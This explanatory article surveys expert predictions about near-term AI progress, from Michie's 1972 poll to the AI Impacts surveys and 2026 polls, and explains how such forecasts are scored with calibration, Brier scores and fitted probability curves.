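# What AI experts predicted for the near term, and how the predictions fared

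## What counts as a near-term prediction and how it is scored

A forecast counts as near-term if it concerns roughly the five years after it was made, so a near-term forecast from 2021 covers the period to about 2026. Researchers and industry figures in artificial intelligence (AI) have made such forecasts since the 1970s. Some expected useful products built on existing methods. Others expected a dramatic advance, such as human-level machines, a sharp acceleration of progress, or the solution of a famous open problem in mathematics.

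Two forecasts for 2030 come from the same people, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose members regularly answer questions from the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how well people predict. According to the Hungarian news article Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the panel's experts expected generative AI, the kind that produces text or code on request, to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. The panel also considered a scenario of rapid progress by that year, in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, compresses years of research into days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer on its own. *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, puts the average expert's probability for this scenario at 23%. (A commenter on the announcement objected that it misreports the answers, which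 were not plain probabilities, so the 23% is best taken as a rough sign of how seriously the panel took the idea.)

One forecast can be accurate even if the other is badly wrong. Suppose that by 2030 AI assists with 40% of work hours, nearly all of it drafting emails and tidying spreadsheets. The experts would have badly underestimated use, but nothing close to the rapid scenario would have happened. Or suppose a laboratory finishes a system in late 2030 that does everything in the scenario, before most offices have changed how they work. The 18% forecast might then be about right, even though few of the experts expected such a system by that year.

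### Capability, deployment and dramatic advance

Many questions about capability, or what a system can do, involve forecasting when an AI system will first achieve a named task, called a milestone. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, uses a list of 39 such tasks, from folding laundry to writing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by Taylor Swift. Respondents had to say when each task would be "feasible". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the point when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for the task in under a year if it chose to.

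Other capability questions concern a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems on which researchers score AI systems. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* describes one benchmark, FrontierMath, as hundreds of original problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days, written so that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. A third measure, the time horizon, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. A system with a 50% time horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, but it may still fail at some five-minute tasks.

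Deployment is the use of AI in products and work, which analysts measure in hours, revenue or the share of firms that have adopted it. It can lag behind capability for years. A robot that folds laundry in a laboratory, for example, meets a capability milestone even if no household uses one. Deployment can also grow without any advance in capability, as more firms adopt systems already on sale. An accurate forecast of capability milestones is therefore of little use for predicting adoption.

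The AI Impacts surveys use the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) for the dramatic advance. Grace and colleagues define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, except tasks where being human is the qualification, such as serving on a jury. Respondents also read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," so HLMI under this definition could exist while most people still go to work.

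Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, but surveys define it differently. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026 and defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. According to Playtech's article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists by that definition. A researcher who gave that answer could consistently expect high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in the 2040s, because HLMI must do every task, including physical work such as wiring a house, better and more cheaply than human workers. Comparing AGI dates across surveys is therefore nearly meaningless without their definitions.

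All of these questions need a resolution, a ruling on what happened, by criteria fixed when the forecasters answered. Some are easy to rule on because they specify the tasks, the measure and the date. For example, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) includes a question about the best score that any system would achieve by 31 December 2025 on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems that METR devised. Whether something was "feasible" is much harder to rule on, since somebody has to judge what a laboratory could have built had it tried. For AGI, one tournament made the philosopher Nick Bostrom the judge, and forecasters estimated the chance that he would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk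 forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters have a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-run questions, usually about world events, but they may know no more about AI than any other careful reader of the news.

### Two ways of asking for a date

AI Impacts uses two forms of question to ask experts when they expect something, and randomly assigns each respondent to one form for the whole survey. In one form, respondents give the years by which the event is 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the other, they give the probability of the event within three periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years.

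Both forms of the question should produce the same curve of probability over time, but people forecast later arrival when given a year and asked for a probability than when given a probability and asked for a year. In the raw answers to the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years when naming a year, but only a 30% chance over the same period when naming a probability (Adamczewski 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*). Grace and colleagues weight the two forms equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

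Near-term forecasts are easier to judge when the question fixes the year. If experts are asked how likely an event is by 2028, their forecasts can be checked at the end of that year. An expert asked instead for the year by which the event is 50% likely may answer 2047, which leaves little to check for two decades.

### What a median year leaves open

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The researchers' combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2042, Portfolio reports. Some of that probability may well fall in the next few years, and the other 50% covers every later year and the possibility that HLMI never arrives. The forecast therefore doesn't mean that the researchers expect HLMI in 2042 specifically, or that they ruled it out for 2030.

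How much of a forecast's probability falls before 2030 depends on the shape of its curve. For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues reported a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047, and Adamczewski marks two further points on their curve, 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110. The chance by 2030 was therefore between 10% and 20%, and nearer to 20%, which a summary giving only the 2047 median would leave out. The 2024 survey had an earlier median, so its figure for 2030 may be similar or somewhat higher, but this is a guess, because the median can change while the early part of the curve stays the same.

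Grace and colleagues derived the early probability by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and then averaging the curves, which can hide disagreement among respondents. Among those who estimated the chance of HLMI within ten years, the mean answer was about 18%, but half gave 10% or less. At least 15% gave zero, and at least 15% gave 50% or more. The mean therefore describes almost none of the respondents, because a minority who think HLMI may well be close raise it above the estimates of the majority, who think it very unlikely.

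Adamczewski summarized the answers differently. He took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean, and pooled HLMI with a sister question about the automation of every occupation, for which respondents gave far later dates. His curve reaches a 20% chance in 2048, while the published HLMI curve reaches it in 2031. He has very low confidence that the median is the better choice, and pooling the two questions is also debatable. The near-term end of these curves, which matters most for a five-year forecast, is therefore sensitive to how the analyst combines the answers. He advises reporting at least two points on the curve along with the spread of opinion, and never the median year alone.

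Experts' forecasts can differ widely. LEAP asked its experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize) by 2040. A quarter of them gave a likelihood of 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to the review of forecasting methods in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026).

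### Calibration and the Brier score

If an expert gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving by the end of the year and it arrives, she may still have judged the odds correctly, because events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. An outcome is stronger evidence against a forecast that gave it a lower probability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance to what happened in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 tries, so this result is a good reason to doubt the figure, though it is still only one event.

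Testing a forecaster properly requires many forecasts. She is well calibrated if events she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. If she makes twenty forecasts at 20%, about four should come true. Two to six would be unremarkable, but twelve would show that she had been far too sceptical. This assumes that the outcomes are independent, which in AI they often are not. One improvement in language models can raise scores on both a mathematics test and a reading test, so a forecaster who failed to predict that improvement will appear to have made two separate mistakes.

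Calibration alone is a low bar. Someone who knows that about one milestone in five arrives on time can say "20%" to every question and be well calibrated without knowing anything about any particular milestone. The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. For each question, write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the probability, and square the gap. The score is the average of these squares:

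Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A score of 0 is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a person who answers 50% to every question gets 0.25. In an invented example, three forecasters each estimate the probability of five milestones, one of which is reached.

| Forecaster | Probability for the milestone that arrived | Probability for each of the other four | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
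| Ana | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Chloe | 60% | 10% | 0.04 |

Ana's score is (0.8² + 4 × 0.2²) ÷ 5, or 0.16. On the one milestone that arrived, Ben did better than Ana, scoring 0.25 against her 0.64. Ana is ahead over all five because Ben's 50% was much too high for the four that didn't arrive. Chloe does best because she had some idea which milestone would arrive.

Because the errors are squared, a forecaster can expect her best score by announcing the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability p but announces q, her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q equals p. If she believes 20%, for example, she can expect a worse score from announcing either 5% or 50%.

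A Brier score needs a baseline because some questions are easier than others. Anyone can score well on a list of unlikely events by giving each a low probability. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore compared its participants with two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the recent trend. An expert who cannot beat those rules has not shown that her knowledge of AI improves her forecasts.

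For forecasts of a quantity, such as the 18% of work hours, a scorer can record how far the true figure was above or below the median forecast. If a forecaster also gives ranges that she thinks each have an 80% chance of containing the true figure, about four in five of those ranges should contain it.

### From interviews to tournaments

The evidence ranges from interviews, which can seldom be scored, to tournaments designed for scoring. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading laboratories. Such interviews bring out reasons and disagreements, but seldom a probability with a date. Public statements by company leaders sometimes include a date, but these leaders chose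 to speak and often have a product to sell. Large surveys show how opinion is spread across a defined population. The 2024 AI Impacts survey drew on 1,580 researchers after invitations to nearly 20,000 addresses, but it probably included too few from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts took its names. The respondents are experts in AI and not necessarily in forecasting; Grace, in *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, says their answers should be treated as "rough estimates". Recurring panels such as LEAP question their members repeatedly, which makes it possible to track changes in opinion and check predictions as their dates pass. In tournaments, every participant gives probabilities on precise questions and receives a score, but the results come slowly. When the Forecasting Research Institute published its first assessment of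 the 2022 tournament, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes, and the next batch resolves in 2030.

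## Polls and interviews that ask whether a breakthrough is near

The oldest known poll of AI experts is also one of the few in which they gave separate dates for useful products and human-level machines. Sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or near the field estimated in 1972 how long it would take to achieve "significant industrial spin-off" and a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. They also estimated when AI would contribute to the study of the brain, and when brain research would contribute to AI. Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh published the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), though AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that nobody seems sure whether he ran the poll himself.

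Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, reports that 27% of respondents expected the human-level system within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The options were coarse. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, thinks there were only five, so someone who expected the system in 35 years may have rounded up to 50.

The 27% who expected such machines by 1992 were wrong. Another 32% expected them by 2022, but Portfolio reports that the AI researchers who answered that year's AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50% chance only by 2059. The 42% who said more than 50 years have not been wrong so far, but their answer covers any date after 2022.

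The median of these answers was 50 years, longer than in almost every survey up to 2015, when Grace made the comparison. This doesn't fit the familiar story that AI's pioneers always thought success was 20 years away. That story is based mostly on public statements, such as the mathematician I. J. Good's guess in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. People who publish a date tend to be more optimistic than colleagues who only answer surveys.

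The answers about industrial spin-off are harder to score, because Michie plotted them as a curve and gave no figures in his text. Later accounts of the poll discuss only the answers about human-level intelligence. The spin-off itself is easier to date. In 1973 Michie could already point to DENDRAL, a program that outperformed post-doctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compounds. By the early 1980s companies were making money from "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to one narrow job. One of them, R1, configured orders for new computers at the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development, with savings of about $10 million a year. Muehlhauser takes these figures from a standard textbook. Anyone who predicted in 1972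 that industrial spin-off would take ten to fifteen years was therefore about right.

AI experts have predicted specific products too early, as well as human-level machines. In the same period, Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1974) asked experts about such products for *Intelligent machines are on the way*, and the dates they gave were much too early. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and then revise their own. The experts expected prototypes of a universal game player by 1980, which a person could teach a new game as one would teach a human opponent. They expected prototypes of "full-fledged robot tutors" by the early 1980s. In 1980 programmers were still writing a separate program for each game, and no machine could tutor a pupil in conversation on most school subjects until the language models of the 2020s.

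R1 succeeded because its job was narrow. A machine that learns any game from an explanation needs something close to general intelligence, so predicting a date for that "product" meant predicting a date for a dramatic advance. Firschein and colleagues acknowledged the obstacles in the same article, listing unsolved problems such as how a computer could find its own best way of representing a problem and how it could pick out the relevant objects in a scene.

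### Small polls from 2006 to 2018

The next known poll about human-level AI was in 2005, and polls from then on mostly dropped the question about products. In July 2006, researchers met at Dartmouth College for AI@50, a conference marking 50 years since the workshop that launched the field. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, reports that 82% of those polled at the conference expected machines to match human intelligence in more than 50 years or never. At most 18% expected it by 2056. The 82% combines two quite different opinions, that human-level AI would arrive after 2056 and that it would never arrive. The poll does not show what participants expected from AI by 2011.

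For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom collected more informative answers in 2012 and 2013. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 replied. Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist. By Müller and Bostrom's definition, a machine counts as HLMI if it can do most people's jobs no worse than an average person would. The AI Impacts definition is stricter because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows each group's median years.

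| Group | 10% likely by | 50% likely by | 90% likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Members of the Greek association for AI | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited authors in AI | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

All four of the years by which respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving have passed, and few people would say that it had arrived by any of them. This hardly counts against the forecasts, since 10% is a low probability. The answers are more useful as a record that, in 2012, a typical respondent saw about a 10% chance that machines would be able to do most human jobs within a decade or so.

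People who attend conferences on AGI were only ten years more optimistic than the field's most-cited authors, with a median forecast of 2040 rather than 2050. The real gap may be wider, since only 29 of the 100 most-cited authors replied, and those who think the question silly had little reason to answer.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, ran a one-question survey in 2016 on when experts expected superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports 80 answers, a response rate of 41%. Nobody chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni headlined his article on the results with the claim that most experts don't see AI as much of a threat. His numbers are compatible with those of Müller and Bostrom,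 because someone who expected machines to do most jobs by 2040, and to far surpass the best human minds some years later, would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's survey.

Etzioni's ten years ended in 2026, and the unanimous answer that superintelligence would not arrive by then was correct, at least in the opinion of most researchers. In an October 2026 poll, described below, only 5.9% said that superintelligence already existed.

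Ford (2018) got even later dates in interviews for *Architects of Intelligence*. He asked 23 prominent people in AI for the year by which AGI would be at least 50% likely. Five declined, and the other 18 gave dates that averaged 2099, according to The Verge (2018). Only two let Ford print their names beside their dates, and they gave the earliest and latest dates. The futurist Ray Kurzweil said 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. Without Brooks's answer, the average would still be about 2093.

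Ford's question did not address the near term, but Brooks added a prediction for 2029. Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018) reports him saying that machines would be only as smart as a mouse by then. Whether that proves correct in three years will depend on which machine is compared with a mouse, and on what task. Language models already win medals in mathematics, but a household robot may still be worse than a mouse at crossing a cluttered floor.

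### Whether current methods are enough

By 2025 some leaders of AI companies were saying AGI might be a year or two away, and pollsters began asking whether existing methods could produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) convened a panel of 24 experienced researchers under its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM. Between summer 2024 and spring 2025 the panel reviewed 17 topics, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. Of these, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. Scaling up means building larger models and training them with more data and computing power.

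Press reports changed the meaning slightly. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* says over three-quarters of respondents believe that scaling alone will not lead to AGI, which is firmer than the survey's "unlikely". A caption to a news story by Tom Barfield applies the finding to large language models, although "current AI approaches" could cover much more. As for what was missing, 60% of respondents thought that human-like thinking would require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

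The panel's researchers listed weaknesses they considered fundamental, including poor long-term planning and the inability to learn continuously. The planning criticism now looks weaker. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which a system has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan its actions without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) also reports that the model scored 99.9% when additional software preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. Neither score provides much evidence about continuous learning.

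It is also hard to say whether Astra's results count for or against the 76%, because nobody specified in advance how different a method had to be to no longer count as a "current approach". If Astra is a scaled-up version of what existed in early 2025, its results would count against the majority. If the training methods or the software around the model are new, the majority could reply that this was exactly what they thought was needed.

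The AAAI question had no date either. A respondent could think scaling insufficient and still expect AGI within three years, believing that someone would find the missing idea. The Cybernews poll shows that some researchers do think this. It surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. According to Playtech, they answered as follows on AGI.

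| Answer | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| AGI already exists | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within the next two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| It cannot be built | 3.9% | 4 |

On a separate question, 52.4% (about 54 people) said that reaching AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

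About 68 of the 103 researchers said that AGI exists or will arrive within five years, and 54 said that it requires a breakthrough, so at least 19 must have given both answers. Presumably few of those 19 meant that AGI already exists and still requires a breakthrough. The rest expect the breakthrough within about five years. A news report that "most researchers say a breakthrough is needed" would be accurate, but readers would be wrong to conclude that most of them think AGI is far off.

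The same respondents answered a question about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system helps to create a better version of itself, which then continues the process with less human involvement. About a quarter (26.2%) said it already exists, and 21.4% expected it within two years. The definition may be too loose for these answers to show that respondents expected a dramatic acceleration. AI companies already use their models to write code for the next ones, and a respondent could reasonably count this as self-improvement without expecting progress to speed up much.

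The Cybernews poll had 103 respondents. If they had been drawn at random from all AI researchers, the usual margin of error would put the share who think AGI exists somewhere between 14% and 30%. The share who want a breakthrough, 52.4% in the poll, could be anywhere from 43% to 62%, so it might not be a majority. The sample was probably not random, and the margin of error doesn't account for that. People who follow the argument about AGI closely may be more willing to fill in an online form about it, and 43.7% of the respondents were in Europe against 21.4% in North America, where several of the leading laboratories are. The latest AI Impacts survey had 1,580 respondents, so chance affects its results much less, but Portfolio gives its response rate as 10%, so it could still be skewed by who chose to reply.

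The timing may also have mattered, because a month before the poll two company heads, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, had said publicly that AGI was here or probably here. The Cybernews figures support the modest claim that by autumn 2026 a fair number of publishing researchers, not just company executives, believed AGI had arrived.

### What the mathematicians expected

Interviews can reveal combinations of opinion that a multiple-choice form hides. In July 2026 Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, published *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, based on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Philadelphia. They had a lot of recent AI progress to explain. In May an internal OpenAI model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in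 discrete geometry. In July a mathematician at Anthropic announced that the company's model Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions.

Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, was "quite confident" that AI would very shortly be robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians now do, and he was joining OpenAI's safety team. Yu Deng, who won the same prize that week, predicted that AI would help mathematicians without replacing them. He thought people would supply new theories and frameworks, and AI would fill in technical details.

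Many of the others were closer to Deng's view, including some who had no doubt that the systems would improve. They based this on their own work. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student who pays $200 a month for an AI coding tool, has it search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review his drafts, but he settles on the idea and the method first. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct an example that was one piece of a larger project. The use that interviewees mentioned most was finding techniques in unfamiliar parts of the literature. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University said that colleagues feel less threatened by a powerful search engine than by a system that proves theorems. He also found early-career mathematicians more anxious, because they are less established.

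Deng and Tsimerman might give similar answers to a poll asking when AI will surpass mathematicians at their current work, but they differ over what mathematicians would do next. Deng expects AI to get stronger and says that mathematicians will then "redefine what are technical details", as they did when computers took over long calculations. Twelve years earlier, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had described the same habit of deciding that whatever a laptop can do is "not mathematics anymore". This has worked for decades and may continue to, but Tsimerman doubts it will. When interviewees suggested that AI would never be good at building new theories, he pointed out that people had earlier said it would never do mathematics at all, and then that it might win contests but would never do research.

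Tsimerman has the better record on capability, since each of those barriers has fallen. That doesn't mean the last barrier will fall soon, and Deng's forecast is mostly about the profession, where little had changed by July. But almost nothing could refute Deng's view, because he can call the rest technical detail as long as somebody still chooses the problems. A forecast of how many mathematicians universities will employ in 2031 would be much easier to check.

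News in the following months did little to settle the matter. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), published on 27 November, credits AI systems with helping to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. One trade-press article is weak evidence for such a large claim. Even when software has checked every step of a proof, mathematicians have to confirm that the statement it checked is the actual conjecture. If the proof holds, it is a dramatic advance by any definition. But VentureBeat also says that people set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to interpret the results. This is the division of labour Deng predicted, but with a far larger share of the work going to the machine.

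### Who answers, and what can be scored

The choice of respondents can change a poll's result more than anything in the question. In 2018, the year of Ford's book, two companies that work on general AI, SingularityNET and GoodAI, polled people at a conference on human-level AI in Prague. Nearly 40% expected AGI in five to ten years, 28% expected it within two decades, and 2% thought it would never come, according to Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018). Ford's interviewees, asked the same year for the date by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving, gave an average of 2099. The questions weren't identical, but the gap probably has more to do with who attends a conference on human-level AI. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys*, which lists such polls back to 1972, warns that several of the groups are likely to contain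 too many especially optimistic people.

Experts may also have reasons to answer in a particular way. Michie and nine other prominent researchers and industry figures met in Italy in June 1972 to discuss the dangers of machine intelligence, and concluded that it was too early to speculate about its effects on society. The history *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents* argues that they were disingenuous, partly because their funding was under threat. The British government did soon end its support for AI research in all but two universities. A researcher in that position might well want to promise industry something soon while placing thinking machines, and the worries they cause, far in the future. There is no evidence that this incentive swayed the 67 people in Michie's poll, but publishing their answers anonymously would not have removed it.

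It is also hard to tell which respondents are experts, because they often have to rate their own expertise. Firschein and colleagues had intended to give more weight to the real experts in their Delphi study, but they found that true experts tended to rate themselves modestly and novices generously, so nearly everyone ended up as "moderately expert".

Few of the answers in these polls can be scored, and nearly all of those depend on whether human-level AI had arrived by a given year. It had not, so the earliest dates in Michie's poll were wrong, Etzioni's respondents were right to rule out the next ten years, and the 10% forecasts in Müller and Bostrom's poll look reasonable. An expert who understood the field deeply would have scored the same on those questions as someone who always says "not yet". To tell them apart, a pollster would have needed several questions about smaller advances,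 some of which did happen.

Some of the Prague respondents predicted AGI by 2028, and the two-year predictions in the Cybernews poll run until October of that year. It is unclear whether anyone will be able to judge if these predictions came true. As AGI Society observes, neither Huang nor Brockman offered a definition or a test when they announced that AGI had arrived. Cybernews did give its respondents a definition, but they still disagreed about whether such a system existed.

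## What published AI researchers predicted in the large surveys

AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, October 2023 and December 2024, asking when they expected dozens of smaller advances as well as human-level machines. The questions were nearly the same each time, so the answers show how opinion has changed. AI Impacts counts 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents in the four rounds.

### Who answered

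For the first two rounds, AI Impacts contacted researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, and tried to reach everyone who had published at any of the six venues in the previous year. The wider pool could have brought in people with different opinions, making the rounds hard to compare. Grace and colleagues therefore compared the answers of the NeurIPS and ICML researchers with those of the full 2023 sample, and found them very similar.

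The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people with strong views about AI risk would have no special reason to open it. AI Impacts first sent it to two small groups and offered $50 to one. That group replied so much more often that AI Impacts then offered everyone the money. In 2023, 15% of the people with working addresses took the survey, and in 2024 about 10% did. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

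These response rates are ordinary for a survey of this size, but 85 to 90% of the people invited did not answer, and their views may differ from those of the people who did. To see who was underrepresented in 2023, Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who hadn't. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. This seems to have had little effect on the predicted dates, because citation counts had no significant effect on when people expected HLMI and most other characteristics made little difference.

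Region was the exception, as respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. People in Asia were also somewhat less likely to reply, so Grace concludes that a perfectly representative sample would have given a slightly earlier date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the opposite worry, that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field.

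The shortage of people from the leading AI companies is harder to correct for. Industry researchers answered much like academics, but "industry" covers an engineer at a bank as well as one at OpenAI, so this finding is weak evidence about the leading companies. Judging by Field and colleagues' interviews, a survey with more researchers from those companies might well have produced earlier dates, though nobody knows by how much.

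Most respondents also don't spend much time on forecasting. In 2023, only 7.6% said they had given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would be developed. The typical respondent finished the survey in about 16 minutes.

### How three answers become a curve

Suppose a respondent, Mira, gets a form that asks for years. She answers that HLMI is 10% likely within 5 years, 50% likely within 15 and 90% likely within 35. Her answers give three points on a curve that rises from 0% towards 100%, and the analyst has to estimate the rest of the curve.

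AI Impacts does this with a gamma distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. One number, the shape, controls how slowly the probability builds up at the start. The other, the scale, stretches the curve along the time axis. A computer adjusts both until the curve passes as close as possible to the three points. For Mira, a shape of 2 and a scale of 9 years work almost perfectly, and her chance of HLMI within t years becomes

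F(t) = 1 − (1 + t/9) × e^(−t/9)

This gives 11% at 5 years, 50% at 15 and 90% at 35, which is very close to her answers. It also gives 4% at 3 years and 31% at 10, though she gave no figures for those years. A curve from another common family, the log-normal, can pass within about three percentage points of all her answers and give less than 2% at 3 years. The two curves would look similar on a chart running to 2100, but the first gives more than twice the probability of HLMI in the next three years.

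When respondents are asked for probabilities, their forecasts depend even more on the fitted curve. The earliest date they are asked about is ten years away, so the curve supplies every probability before then. The 2023 results give a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, only four years after the survey. For about half the respondents, the forecast for that date is extrapolated from answers about later years.

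The analysts cleaned the 2023 survey answers before using them. Some people who were asked for a number of years wrote a date such as 2033, which the analysts converted to 10. They converted "never" to 100 million years. They also removed answers from 196 people, about 7% of respondents, who gave probabilities that fell over time. These probabilities can't fall, because an event that has happened by 2033 has also happened by 2043. The errors suggest that a fair number of respondents found the format confusing or were in a hurry.

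To combine the curves, AI Impacts averages everyone's probabilities at each date. Suppose two sceptics join Mira, and both think HLMI is 10% likely within 30 years, 50% within 100 and 90% within 230. Mira's probability for HLMI within 15 years is 50%, and each sceptic's is about 3%. The average is 18%, although nobody in the group believes anything close to that. The median is 3%, and it would be the same whatever Mira believed.

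It isn't obvious whether the average or the median is better. If all three people are equally likely to be right, the average is sensible, because Mira's view deserves a third of the weight. But if people sometimes answer carelessly, one wild answer can move the average a long way while barely changing the median.

Adamczewski's curve and the published one differ by 17 years at the 20% mark. The use of medians explains only part of this difference, because including the answers about occupations also made his date later.

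### What the researchers expected by 2028

The near-term forecasts are mostly about the 39 tasks. In 2023, each respondent predicted when AI would be able to do four of them, chosen at random, which gave about 250 forecasts per task. Grace and colleagues combined these forecasts the same way they combined the HLMI answers.

Several tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2028, including these:

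- Build a website that can take payments, from a set of specifications, including the parts that users don't see and the secure payment system, with no further help from people.
- Produce a song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new song by a particular artist.
- Download an openly available language model and fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose) after reading a one-sentence description of the job. The result has to score better on a benchmark chosen in advance.

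A website that takes payments is worth money to thousands of small firms, and one programmer can build it with known methods. The fine-tuning task is a small piece of AI research, and a system that does it reliably could help build its successors. The researchers therefore expected both useful products and some automation of their own work within five years.

Respondents were less hopeful that people would understand these systems. Of the 912 asked whether users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a typical leading system's choices, only 20% thought this more likely than not. The system would have to explain its internal process correctly and in terms a person could follow, so a plausible explanation made up afterwards would not count.

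For most of the 39 tasks, the combined forecast reached 50% within ten years. Grace and colleagues write that all but four did so, but they go on to list six that took longer:

| Task | Years until 50% likely | Approximate year |
|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world after spending time in it | 12 | 2035 |
| Replicate a study from a leading machine-learning conference | 12 | 2035 |
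| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 17 | 2040 |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 19 | 2042 |
| Routinely find and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 27 | 2050 |

Five of the six tasks are research or close to it, and only the wiring is physical work. The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant within ten years, but they thought a system that could write a good machine-learning paper on its own was nearly twice as far off. The order of those two predictions already looks doubtful, given the research mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026.

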